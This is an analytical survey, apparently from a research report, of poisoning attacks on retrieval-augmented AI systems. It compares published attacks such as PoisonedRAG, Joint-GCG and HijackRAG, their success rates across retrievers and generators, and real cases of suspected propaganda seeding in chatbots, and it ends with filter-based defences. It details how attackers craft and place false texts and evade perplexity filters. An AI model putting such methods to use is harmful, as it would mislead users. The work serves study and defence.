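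Knowing the retriever barely helped this attack. Tuning the copied question with the retriever's gradients raised the poison's share of the retrieved texts from 96% to 100% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 94% on MS-MARCO. But the ASR, averaged over eight generators and three datasets, was 94.0% with tuning and 93.9% without. A tuning method that only swaps in synonyms retrieved less poison than plain copying did, with a share of 91% on Natural Questions and 84% on MS-MARCO.

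### A narrow set of retrievers

Zou and colleagues ran the untuned attack with Contriever, Contriever-ms (Contriever further trained on MS-MARCO) and ANCE. The ASR was 97%, 96% and 95% respectively on Natural Questions, and at least 99% for all three on HotpotQA. On MS-MARCO it was 91%, 83% and 87%, although the poison made up about the same share of the retrieved texts for each retriever (89% to 91%). The lower success rates with Contriever-ms and ANCE must therefore come from the generation step or from chance. Contriever-ms was built for this kind of question, so it may fill the remaining places with better clean texts.

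This is a small sample of retrievers. Two of the three are versions of the same model. All three date from 2020 or 2021 and compare a single embedding per text, and none searches by keyword.

A newer retriever gave a less uniform result. In Wang and colleagues' Joint-GCG experiments, BGE, an embedding model from 2023, returned far fewer of the untuned MS-MARCO texts than Contriever-ms did, even though every text contained the question. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because the untuned texts seem to have included the row of exclamation marks that the gradient search starts from.

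Whether BGE returns fewer poisoned texts than Contriever-ms depends on the dataset. When Wang and colleagues tuned the string for the generator alone, BGE returned about 74% of the poisoned texts on MS-MARCO and Contriever-ms returned 96%. On Natural Questions, BGE returned at least 96% and Contriever-ms 72%. An attacker therefore can't tell from a retriever's name alone how often it will return a given kind of poisoned text.

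### Text tuned to one retriever

A text tuned to one retriever may lose some of its advantage on another. Wang and colleagues tested Joint-GCG's texts on the retriever that the attacker had not used for tuning. The table gives the share of MS-MARCO questions for which that retriever returned the poisoned text. Where there are two figures, they are for strings tuned with Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B as the generator.

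| Retriever under attack | Untuned text | Tuned on the other retriever | Tuned on the same retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-ms | 98% | 96 / 100% | 100 / 100% |
| BGE | 70% | 87 / 80% | 99 / 99% |

Contriever-ms already returned 98% of the untuned texts, so its results can't show that tuning on BGE transferred, although Wang and colleagues regard that transfer as particularly strong. The results for transfer from Contriever-ms to BGE are more informative. Tuning on BGE itself raised BGE's retrieval by 29 points, and tuning on Contriever-ms raised it by 17 and 10 points, or between a third and three-fifths as much. When the attacker had the wrong generator, only about a fifth of the gain in ASR remained.

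The formula for the same-model advantage also works for retrievers, with the retriever used for tuning in place of the crafting model. The advantage in retrieval rate is 8 points for the strings tuned with Llama3 and 9.5 for those tuned with Qwen2. The loss in ASR could be larger, because these strings are also fitted to the clean texts around them, and a different retriever returns different clean texts. Wang and colleagues report only retrieval rates for this test, so the size of the loss in ASR is unknown.

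Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind CorruptRAG, also report success rates in *HIJACKRAG*. Their injected instructions order the generator to print a fixed phrase. The attacker starts with a pool of diverting passages from a prompt-hacking competition and picks the five that bring the whole text closest to the question, as measured by a chosen retriever. The paper calls this a black-box attack, although the selection uses the retriever's similarity scores.

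They made texts with each of three retrievers and tested them on all three, apparently using Natural Questions. In the next table, "matched" means the attacker chose the texts with the victim's retriever. "Swapped" means the attacker used the other retriever in the pair, with one figure for each direction.

| Pair of retrievers | Retrieved, matched | Retrieved, swapped | ASR, matched | ASR, swapped |
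|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever and Contriever-ms | 100 / 99% | 92 / 84% | 85 / 91% | 80 / 79% |
| Contriever and ANCE | 100 / 100% | 86 / 70% | 85 / 95% | 86 / 63% |
| Contriever-ms and ANCE | 99 / 100% | 92 / 91% | 91 / 95% | 94 / 83% |

The same-retriever advantage in ASR is 8.5, 15.5 and 4.5 points respectively. The two versions of Contriever were not the closest pair. Contriever-ms and ANCE were both trained on MS-MARCO, and shared training data may matter more here than a shared origin.

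These losses occurred even though every text contained the full question. The rest of the text was not about the question's subject, unlike PoisonedRAG's prose. Without the question, HijackRAG's texts never reached the top five on any dataset, whereas PoisonedRAG's prose alone filled 48% of those places on Natural Questions. The success of a copied question therefore seems to depend less on the particular retriever when the prose around it is on topic.

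RefineRAG avoids copying the question, because a filter can look for that repetition, and relies on word replacements tuned on Contriever. With Vicuna-7B as the generator, Wang and colleagues, who are not the Joint-GCG group, measured these success rates:

| Retriever under attack | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever, used for tuning | 85% | 81% |
| Contriever-ms | 80% | 66% |
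| ANCE | 68% | 60% |

RefineRAG loses 17 points on one dataset and 21 on the other when the retriever is ANCE. PoisonedRAG's copied questions worked almost as well on ANCE as on Contriever, so ANCE is not generally resistant to poison. RefineRAG's text is less conspicuous than PoisonedRAG's, but its attacker depends more on guessing the retriever correctly.

### When the question is unknown too

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the exact question. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) drops that assumption in an attack on systems that retrieve documentation to help write code. The attacker wants the generator to recommend a malicious software package and has to get the poisoned documentation retrieved for requests nobody has seen in advance.

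The attacker collects similar programming questions and finds the documents that a substitute retriever returns for them. A gradient search then adds a string of up to 20 tokens to each document, at whichever line ending brings the document closest on average to the questions that retrieved it. Ye and colleagues used 80% of their questions for tuning and kept the rest for testing. With about three tuning questions per document, poisoned documents took more than half of the top ten places in the Python and Rust tests. This is partly because the attacker poisoned every relevant document that the tuning questions found.

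In these tests, a high retrieval rate did not guarantee a successful attack. Some generators often received the poisoned documents but rarely recommended the package, especially when its name was a misspelling of a well-known one. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the models' ability to correct typing errors.

### Tuning that makes poison worse

Tuning poisoned texts on a substitute retriever can also work worse than not tuning them at all. As a baseline for RIPRAG, Lv and colleagues tuned PoisonedRAG's texts on Contriever and planted them in a system that uses other retrievers. With GLM4-9B as the generator and one poisoned text per question, the tuned texts had an ASR of 22% on Natural Questions, compared with 29% for untuned texts that simply copied the question.

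The tuned text did worse in ten of the twelve combinations of generator and dataset in this setting, so the seven-point gap on one dataset is less likely to be chance. The tuned text's mean ASR was 30%, compared with 36% for the untuned text. Lv and colleagues give two reasons: the gradients came from the wrong retriever, and the token replacements made the text less readable, so the generator was less likely to base its answer on it.

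The simpler system helps separate these reasons because its first stage is Contriever, the retriever used for tuning. The tuned poison did worse there too, with a mean ASR of 33% compared with 37% without tuning. Most of the loss therefore occurred even when the first-stage retriever matched, and using a different retriever added only about one and a half points. Both systems also use a reranker, for which the attacker did not tune the text, so the loss not explained by the retriever mismatch could come from reranking or from damage to the prose.

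When Zou and colleagues planted five tuned texts without a reranker, tuning did no harm on average. The damage may matter more when the generator receives one tuned text alongside nine clean ones.

### Reworded questions and generated searches

Many systems reword a user's question before searching, so the retriever never receives the string the attacker copied. To test the effect, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of each question. The table shows the poison's share of the retrieved texts and the ASR, before and after paraphrasing.

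| Dataset | Copied question | Question tuned to the retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 96 / 97% → 83 / 87% | 100 / 97% → 94 / 93% |
| HotpotQA | 100 / 99% → 100 / 93% | 100 / 94% → 100 / 86% |
| MS-MARCO | 89 / 91% → 70 / 79% | 94 / 90% → 80 / 81% |

When the question was reworded, retrieval of poison that copied the original question fell by 13 points on Natural Questions and 19 on MS-MARCO. Retrieval of poison tuned to the retriever fell by 6 and 14 points, so knowing the retriever helps an attacker more when the wording of the question is uncertain. On HotpotQA, the retriever still returned all the poison, but the ASR fell by 6 to 8 points, so rewording can also change how the generator answers.

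Lv and colleagues tested query rewriting and HyDE on RIPRAG's poison. In HyDE, a language model writes a hypothetical passage that answers the question, and the system searches for texts similar to that passage. The attacker planted one text per question. Each cell gives the ASR on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

| Search method | GLM4-9B | InternLM2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 94 / 100 / 87% | 62 / 86 / 58% |
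| Rewritten question | 76 / 94 / 59% | 51 / 78 / 42% |
| HyDE | 58 / 78 / 41% | 60 / 78 / 33% |

Rewriting lowered the mean attack success rate by 17 points for GLM4-9B and 12 for InternLM2.5-7B. HyDE lowered it by 35 and 12 points, respectively. Lv and colleagues attribute the poison's resilience to their training, which they say rewards broad similarity in meaning instead of matching words. This explanation is doubtful because the similarity reward is BM25, a standard keyword-search score that counts shared words.

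HyDE and similar methods also use a language model to write the search text, so what the retriever returns depends partly on that model, unlike in a basic RAG system. An attacker with the same model could generate likely search texts in advance and write poison to match them. No experiment here has tested this, but it is one way that having the victim's language model might help an attacker meet the retrieval condition after all.

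Agents write a series of searches. In an example from Zou and colleagues, an agent needs the number of episodes in a television season but searches only for the title and season. A copy of the full question in the poisoned text matches such a short search less exactly, which may be one reason PoisonedRAG succeeded much less often against an agent than against the basic system. On HotpotQA, an agent can also split a question about two facts into two searches.

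### Split documents

Operators usually cut long documents into pieces before computing embeddings. Zou and colleagues built a chatbot on 21 million pieces of Wikipedia, each up to 100 words long. Poisoned texts still made up at least 95% of the retrieved results for all three question sets, so a much larger database did not help defend against the attack. But they added the poison as separate texts, so the cutting could not affect it.

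An attacker who edits a Wikipedia article does not control where the RAG system cuts it into pieces. If a poison text of 40 words lies at a random point in a long article, a boundary between 100-word pieces will fall inside it about 39% of the time. A cut just after the copied question leaves one piece that matches the user's question but contains no false answer, and another that contains the false text without the question. A later cut may separate the question from the sentence that states the answer. The attacker can compensate by repeating the question and the claim, but this makes the edit more noticeable. Confundo's training already accounts for such cuts.

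Longer segments are less likely to divide the poison, but they also make it a smaller part of what the retriever encodes. A short false statement may have little effect on the embedding of a long segment. Ye and colleagues, for example, split their documents into segments of length 1,024 to keep code examples together.

### Keyword search and rerankers

Some systems combine embeddings with keyword search, which scores a text by how many of the question's words it contains and gives more weight to rare words. PoisonedRAG's text should score well in keyword search because it includes a copy of the question. RefineRAG's texts would probably score lower because they reproduce only about 55% of the question's wording. RefineRAG's developers acknowledge that they have not tested keyword retrievers.

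Systems that use several retrievers need a way to merge their results. Lv and colleagues used reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each text *d* the score

$$F(d) = \sum_j \frac{1}{c + \mathrm{rank}_j(d)}$$

where $\mathrm{rank}_j(d)$ is the text's position in the list from retriever *j* and *c* is a constant, often 60. Suppose a poison text ranks first in one list but is missing from the other. Its score is 1/61, or about 0.016. A clean text in twentieth place in both lists scores 2/80, or 0.025, and finishes ahead. Merging therefore penalises poison tuned to a single retriever and favours text that any retriever would rank fairly high.

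The more complex of Lv and colleagues' two systems merges results from two recent embedding models. They call it hybrid search but list no keyword search among its components. PoisonedRAG's untuned text succeeded about as often against this system as against the simpler one, which uses Contriever. Copying the question therefore also works on retrievers newer than Contriever and ANCE.

A reranker processes the question and each candidate text together, so it can assess whether the text answers the question rather than compare separate embeddings. False prose that directly answers the question may still score well, since the score measures relevance, not truth. Lv and colleagues use the same reranker in both of their systems and do not report how often the poison passed it, so their results don't show whether reranking removes poison or ranks it higher.

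### Which mismatch costs more

The comparison between retriever and generator depends on how the attacker made the poison. The next table compares the two losses in ASR, in percentage points unless otherwise noted.

| Attack | What the attacker fits to a model | Cost of a different retriever | Cost of a different generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Nothing, apart from checking the prose | 0 to 8 | About 0 |
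| HijackRAG | Choice of text, to a retriever | 5 to 16 | No generator used |
| RefineRAG | Individual words, to a retriever | 5 to 21 | At most about 10 |
| Joint-GCG | A string of tokens, to both models | 8 to 10 points of retrieval | 48 |

For readable poison, the wrong retriever weakens the attack more than the wrong generator does. RefineRAG's figures are the most direct evidence because they come from the same texts and questions. Its figure for the generator's effect is also an upper limit, since some of the generators tested may be harder to mislead. For strings tuned by gradient search, the wrong generator weakens the attack far more than the wrong retriever, at least judging by the published retrieval rates.

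An attacker who copies the question and follows it with on-topic prose avoids most of both drawbacks, but the poison still depends on the wording of the search. On Natural Questions, having GPT-4 paraphrase the question lowered PoisonedRAG's attack success rate by ten points, while replacing Contriever with either of the other two retrievers lowered it by no more than two.

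## What transfer does and does not show about real attacks

Readable poison often works on a generator that its author never used. This supports the view that RAG poisoning is a realistic threat, because an attacker need not find out which model the victim runs. The full argument has four premises:

- *Access:* the attacker can get a false text into the knowledge database.
- *Retrieval:* the retriever returns that text for questions people really ask.
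- *Repetition:* an unknown generator gives the false answer when it reads the text.
- *Escape:* no moderator, filter or reader catches the text or the answer.

Transfer between models is evidence only that an attack that works on one model can also work on another. In most experiments, the researchers add the poison to their own copy of a database, ask the question they wrote it for, and score the reply automatically. This guarantees access to the database, makes the poison easier to retrieve than it would be in practice, and leaves nobody who could notice the attack.

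### Multiplying the four steps

Let *a*, *r*, *g* and *u* be the probabilities of access, retrieval, repetition and escape, each on the condition that the earlier steps succeeded. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is

$$P = a \cdot r \cdot g \cdot u$$

The numbers in the next table are invented to show how the formula behaves and are not estimates of real risk. The drop in *g* from 90% to 85% represents fluent poisoned text used against a different generator. The drop to 40% represents a string tuned by gradient search on a model other than the target's.

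| Invented attacker | *a* | *r* | *u* | Total if *g* is 90% | Total if *g* is 85% | Total if *g* is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who edits a public page | 20% | 60% | 50% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| Employee who adds a file to a private database | 100% | 90% | 90% | 73% | 69% | 32% |

Changing the generator reduces both totals by the same proportion, but the outsider loses at most three percentage points, while the employee loses about 40. The outsider's main problem is access. If moderators revert most edits and *a* falls from 20% to 2%, the outsider's total drops to 0.5%, even against the most easily misled generator. Knowing the victim's model therefore matters most to an attacker who has already solved the other three problems and uses optimised poison.

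### Getting a text into the database

Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents and have those edits still in place when someone copies the site. That figure covers the whole encyclopedia, and the chance for a particular article could be much higher or lower. An attacker who wants to change the answer to a popular question probably faces more watchful editors than one who picks an obscure subject.

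How long a false edit lasts also depends on the type of system. If an operator builds the database from a saved copy of Wikipedia, a false edit in that copy stays until the operator loads a new one. A system that searches the live web stops finding the edit soon after a volunteer reverts it, but the attacker can try again at any time.

Zou and colleagues present their Wikipedia chatbot as a real-world test. With five planted texts per question, the attack succeeded on 95% of questions from Natural Questions, 100% from HotpotQA and 94% from MS-MARCO. But they added the texts to their own copy of a 2018 Wikipedia download, so the test shows what happens after an attacker has gained access.

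Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The RAG Paradox*, tested whether an attacker could reach commercial RAG systems through public websites. They argue that these systems list their sources to earn users' trust, but that an attacker can use the lists to choose where to publish. If a system often cites LinkedIn or Wikipedia, anyone with an account there can try to reach it. They created a LinkedIn profile and a Wikipedia entry for a person who does not exist, and both ChatGPT and Perplexity used the material in their answers.

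The main attack uses Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. It breaks a genuine document into short statements of the form "subject, relation, object", negates the relations, shuffles the subjects and objects, and writes a new document from the result. The attacker doesn't need the user's question or any knowledge of the retriever or generator.

Choi and colleagues tried this on two kinds of subject that a language model knows little about: rare species and fictional people, for whom they had first published consistent life stories. They asked five questions about each subject, and both systems answered all of them correctly before the attack.

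| Subject | System | Questions for which it retrieved poison | Correct answers after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional people | ChatGPT | 99% | 5% |
| Fictional people | Perplexity | 99% | 35% |
| Rare species | ChatGPT | 20% | 85% |
| Rare species | Perplexity | 40% | 85% |

Dividing the loss of accuracy by the retrieval rate gives a rough estimate of how often retrieved poison made an answer wrong. For ChatGPT, the estimate is 96% for fictional people and 75% for rare species, while the retrieval rate fell much further, from 99% to 20%. Most of the difference between the two subjects therefore came from retrieval. For Perplexity, the estimates are 66% and 38%, so retrieved poison affected its answers less often than ChatGPT's, but the two products differ in much more than their language models.

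The accuracy figures for species are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 questions per category, so a 15-point drop would be only three answers. Choi and colleagues measured lost accuracy, which is easier for an attacker to cause than a specific false answer. In one of their examples, Perplexity replied that its sources disagreed about whether a frog's snout was pointed or blunt.

The fictional people are a nearly ideal case for the attacker because Choi and colleagues wrote both the true and the false documents about them, and no independent source existed. A new company or a little-known private person may be in a similar position. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their attack would be weaker against a system that searches a larger collection or scores sources for trustworthiness.

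The contrast between the two subjects also shows that multiplying average probabilities can understate an attacker's chances. An obscure subject has fewer editors watching it, fewer true texts competing for retrieval, and fewer readers who would spot an error. Suppose each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time for the obscure half of subjects and 10% of the time for the other half. Each step then averages 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 6%. The true average is 33%, almost all of it from the obscure half. An attacker who can choose the subject can do far better than the averages suggest.

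### Competing with true texts

Repetition depends heavily on how much of the context the attacker controls. Zou and colleagues measured this directly with PaLM 2 as the generator, setting how many of the five texts it read were poison. The poison texts copied the target question.

| Poison texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
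| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Going from five poison texts to one lowered the ASR by 46 to 55 points, while changing the generator moved it by at most nine points on any one dataset. An attacker who can plant several texts but knows nothing about the victim's model is therefore much better off than one who knows the model but can plant only one plain assertion. Attacks designed for a single text narrow this gap by discrediting the correct answer.

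A success rate of 48% with a single text may exaggerate how often the poison overturned a correct answer. Without an attack, the system answered only 70% of the target questions from Natural Questions correctly, 80% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS-MARCO. Even if the poison succeeded on every question the clean system got wrong, it must also have overturned 18 of the 70 correct answers on Natural Questions, or about a quarter. The same calculation gives about two-fifths for HotpotQA and a third for MS-MARCO. These are minimums, because the poison probably failed on some of the questions the clean system got wrong.

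An outsider publishing on the open web will seldom fill all five retrieval places for a well-documented subject, but a handful of pages might be enough for one that nobody else has written about.

### Systems that check or search repeatedly

Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded less often against Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess the retrieved texts, and against an agent of the ReAct type, which alternates between reasoning and searching. With five planted texts per question, the attack success rates were:

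| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Self-RAG | 77% | 87% | 73% |
| CRAG | 78% | 76% | 74% |
| ReAct agent | 72% | 58% | 52% |

The drop in attack success with Self-RAG and CRAG came after retrieval, and tuning the texts to the retriever did not reverse it. Tuned texts had a mean ASR of 76% with Self-RAG and about 75% with CRAG, slightly lower than untuned texts. Both systems mainly check whether a text is relevant and supports the answer. A false text about the right subject can pass both checks, which may be why the attack still worked on most questions.

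The agent was the hardest target, but the tests covered one agent design and used poison written for the user's original wording. According to the outlet Indicator, Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov studied a different attack. They found that deep-research agents, which run many searches to compile a report, often rely on a handful of Reddit and Wikipedia pages for an entire topic, however the user phrases the question. Adding as few as 13 words to one of those pages led the agents to recommend products that do not exist, including an invented cryptocurrency.

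An attacker who adds words to such a page uses its existing rank and needs no copy of the question. Retrieval is much more certain, but access is harder because the attacker has to change one of a few particular pages, which other people read.

### The operator's choices

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, measured how the design of a RAG system affects the attack. They tested all 432 combinations of two datasets, three retrievers, three retrieval depths, three database arrangements, two chunk sizes, two chunk overlaps and two generators. They used 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. A language model wrote the poison texts in an encyclopedic tone, and each text began with a sentence containing both the question and the false claim.

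They then used a regression to estimate the average effect of each choice with the others held constant. These are the five largest effects on the ASR, in percentage points:

| Change to the system | ASR | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as generator instead of Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 | −8.8 |
| Graph-based retriever instead of keyword search | −14.3 | +6.5 |
| BGE embeddings instead of keyword search | −7.3 | +9.8 |
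| Poison in both of two databases instead of one | +6.2 | −6.6 |
| Adding a second, clean copy of the database | −4.4 | +6.0 |

The generator had the largest effect, but this does not contradict the finding that fluent poison transfers easily. Pereira and colleagues wrote all the poison with the same method, using a model they do not name. The 17 points therefore reflect how readily each generator repeats false context (the term $g_v$ in the additive formula) and are not evidence of a same-model advantage.

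Every reply was correct, gave the false answer or declined to answer, so the changes in the three rates must sum to zero. With gpt-oss-120b, the share of refusals fell by 8 points and the share of correct answers by almost 9. About half of the attacker's gain thus corresponds to questions that Llama 4 Scout would have left unanswered. Similarly, the graph-based retriever, which follows links between related documents, lowered the ASR by 14 points but raised the share of correct answers by only 6.5. The rest became refusals.

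The generator was nine percentage points more likely to receive at least one poison text when the system retrieved five texts instead of two. But in Zou and colleagues' experiments, retrieving more texts eventually helped the defender. Their five planted texts already ranked near the top, so the additional texts retrieved were clean. A poison text that ranks fourth, however, reaches the generator if the system retrieves five texts instead of three. An operator cannot tell which effect will dominate without knowing how many texts the attacker has planted and how well they rank.

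Chunk size and overlap hardly affected any of the measures. But the test covered only chunks of 512 and 768 tokens, and a poison paragraph planted as its own document probably fits inside either. The test does not show what happens when a chunk boundary cuts through a false sentence in a long article.

The effects also depended on one another, with the strongest interaction between dataset and retriever. The graph-based retriever kept out much more poison on MS-MARCO than on HotpotQA, where poison reached the generator for nearly every question at the greater retrieval depths. Pereira and colleagues tested two generators and two selected sets of questions, so their percentages may not hold for others.

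### Whether anyone catches the false answer

String matching counts some replies as successes even though they would not mislead a user. In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, the crafting model placed its false claim in an "alternate universe" where John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. GPT-4 repeated this, then added that in our reality the composer was Andrew Lloyd Webber.

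Perplexity's reply about the frog also gave the user a reason to check, since it described the disagreement between its sources. Such warnings depend on the system finding a true text. When every retrieved text is false, as nearly all were for the fictional people, the system has nothing to compare them with, and the user sees a confident answer with citations.

The European Union has sanctioned several Russian state media outlets, and a provider could in principle exclude them by name. But according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Circumvent EU Sanctions on Russian State Media* (2026), Reporters Without Borders found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok allowed users in the EU to access and reproduce the outlets' content. This was not a poisoning attack, because the chatbots were following users' commands. Still, if providers do not reliably exclude outlets on a public list, they are less likely to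 exclude a website that nobody has reported.

### Suspected poisoning in public chatbots

To prove that someone poisoned a deployed system, one would have to show that a person planted the text to change an AI system's answers, that the system retrieved it, and that the answer would have been different without it. Most reports of Russian propaganda in chatbots show only that the system retrieved or cited the text.

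The most detailed case comes from *GEO for Geopolitics* (2026), a report by Carl Miller, Hannah Perry and Flynn Devine for the British think tank Demos. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the business of making content more likely to appear in AI answers. The researchers took 50 false or propagandistic claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, as Nilsson-Julien (2026) describes in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and both the EU and the United States have sanctioned it.

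The researchers asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral about these claims in English, German and French. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, reports 3,000 responses, which is four for each combination of claim, language and model. In 16.6%, the model endorsed the foundation's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. All five models cited the foundation favourably at least once.

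The 16.6% doesn't estimate how often ordinary users receive such answers, because the questions came from the foundation's own articles. Some of the claims were so lurid that few other websites would discuss them, so searches were likely to return the foundation's pages. flyingpenguin's critical blog post *Haversack of RAG* argues that the researchers showed only that chatbots go along with leading questions about one time in six, and that their further claim of deliberate rigging by Russia goes beyond this evidence.

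Miller bases the case for deliberate rigging partly on the websites. The researchers found the foundation's content at 437 different links across a network of sites, which made one source look like many. They also report that 98% of the pages they audited let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, and that the articles use many statistics, little hedging and invented chains of attribution. These features would help a page reach a chatbot, but they would also help it reach search engines and persuade human readers. They are consistent with an operation aimed at AI systems, but they don't prove that the foundation had that aim.

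Copying a story across many sites, whatever the intention, could put several copies of an attacker's text in the model's context. Extra copies raised the attack success rate in experiments by Zou and colleagues and by Pereira and colleagues.

The companies dispute how well the tests represent their products. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the researchers had used a retired model, GPT-4.1 Mini, that was available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished its raw model from its finished product. At least three of the five models, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2, are smaller or faster versions from their developers' ranges, although Miller calls all five "frontier" models.

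Earlier investigations have reached different conclusions about how common the problem is. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from a network of Kremlin-linked sites called Pravda in 33% of answers. Some researchers suspect the network of "LLM grooming", which means publishing in bulk so that language models absorb or retrieve the material. UTS (2025) describes a later audit, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, that put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. UTS concludes that the audit gives the grooming theory "meagre support".

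The wording of the questions may explain some of the disagreement. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British think tank, asked four chatbots more than 300 neutral, biased or malicious questions about the war in Ukraine, in five languages. Euronews' *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (2025) reports that about one answer in five cited Russian state sources, more often when the question was biased or malicious. Asking for evidence of a particular falsehood tends to retrieve pages that assert it, whether or not anyone wrote them for a chatbot. The institute says that limited access to data makes it impossible to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

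Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports an analysis that counted at least 300,000 visits from AI chatbots to eight Kremlin-linked websites in the last three months of 2025. Some users may have asked for the sites by name, so the visits are evidence that the sites reach people through chatbots, but not that those people were deceived.

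### Proven cases and what the attackers needed

The clearest evidence that poisoning works on public systems comes from people who planted the text themselves. Choi and colleagues published documents they knew were false and compared the answers before and after. Reboot Online, a marketing agency that sells generative engine optimisation, similarly published unsubstantiated, damaging claims about a person on third-party websites. SME Today's *New GEO experiment finds competitor sabotage is possible using AI models* (2026) reports that some AI models repeated the claims and others did not. The agency has a commercial interest in showing that such methods work, but the mixed result is plausible because chatbots search different sources and differ in how much weight they give them.

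The attacker did not need to know the victim's model in either experiment. Choi and colleagues wrote their poisoned text with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and misled two commercial products whose inner workings they could not see. Reboot Online exposed several models to the same kind of claim at once. The Foundation to Battle Injustice, if it was trying to influence chatbots at all, reached models from five companies with the same set of articles.

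An attacker who publishes on the open web cannot choose which chatbot will read the page, so they have little reason to tune the text to one of them. The benefit of matching a particular model may also be short-lived. OpenAI has already withdrawn GPT-4.1 Mini, but a false article can stay online and reach later models.

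## Defences that do not depend on the attacker's tools

A false article can remain in a RAG system's knowledge base after the operator replaces the model, so operators need defences that still work when both their model and the attacker's have changed. Hiding which model generates the answers, switching to another vendor's model and relying on providers to refuse attackers' requests all do little against fluent poisoned texts. Limiting who can add texts and how far any one text can change an answer is more useful, because those limits apply whichever model wrote them.

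### Secrecy, switching and refusals

Hiding the generator's name takes almost no effort, but it barely hinders an attacker who writes ordinary prose, because poison written by GPT-4 misled seven other generators about as often as it misled GPT-4. Secrecy helps more against strings tuned by gradient search. In the Joint-GCG experiments, tuning on the wrong generator cut the attack success rate from about 90% to 41%. The same texts without the tuned string already succeeded on about 30% of questions, so even perfect secrecy leaves roughly the same risk as fluent poison.

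Such secrets are also hard to keep. Zou and colleagues justify testing an attacker who knows the retriever by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not rely on the secrecy of its method. They also point out that NVIDIA's ChatRTX, a RAG product, uses a publicly available retriever by default. The same reasoning applies to a widely used generator, which an attacker may guess.

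Switching to another model helps only if the new one is harder to mislead, and that depends on the attack. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested eight generators from four vendors and found that no attack was the most effective everywhere. On HotpotQA, moving from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 would have cut the injected instruction's ASR from 99% to 57% but left the rewritten CorruptRAG text at 91%. An operator who compares models using only one attack could therefore choose badly. Switching also removes most of the benefit of a string tuned on the old generator, until the attacker tunes a string on the new one.

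Some operators might run models from several vendors and compare their answers. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, tested a panel of Claude, Mistral and Llama models as part of a larger defence. All three models read the same retrieved texts, so the same poison could mislead them all. Agreement between the models reached 0.96 in a test where the attack succeeded on nearly 99% of questions. Here, agreement is a sign that poison fills the context, and a defence that accepts whatever answer the models agree on will accept the false one.

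Refusals by model providers do not stop an attacker who fills in a template or runs an open-weight model. They also do not stop gradient search, because the attacker needs a model's weights for it and so already has a copy that no provider controls.

### Traces of how the text was made

Filters that examine the text itself depend on the attacker's tools in a different way. The best-known measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a low probability to the words of a text. For a text of *n* tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

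$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the filter uses Llama 2 to calculate the perplexity of every text in the database and treats those above a threshold as poison. This should catch jumbled strings from a gradient search, since few models would assign them a high probability.

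Fluent poison gets past the perplexity filter. Zou and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG's texts did not have higher perplexity than clean ones. Mohanty and colleagues give the filter's AUC in that experiment as 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS-MARCO. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poison text has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Values this far below 0.5 mean that the poison was usually more predictable than the clean text.

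An operator could reverse the rule and flag text that is unusually predictable, which would give AUCs of 0.75 and 0.88 on the same data. But GPT-4 wrote this poison, and poison written by another model or a person might be less predictable. The reversed filter could also remove accurate text written with a model's help.

A filter that checks a whole database can remove many clean texts even if its error rate is small. The Natural Questions database has about 2.7 million texts, so a filter that wrongly flags 1% of them would remove about 27,000 clean texts. Zou and colleagues planted only 500 poison texts in it. Checking only the retrieved texts avoids this loss but adds work to every question.

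An attacker can also train a model to evade a perplexity filter. Hu and colleagues rewarded the model that writes Confundo's poisoned text for low perplexity, so its output should pass such a filter.

Another filter in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* measures the length, or norm, of each text's embedding. If a retriever ranks texts by dot product, a longer embedding can raise a text's score, so texts tuned to the retriever may have abnormally long embeddings. This filter could catch some optimised poison regardless of the generator, but it could miss a plain false passage that copies the question, which can rank highly without an abnormal norm.

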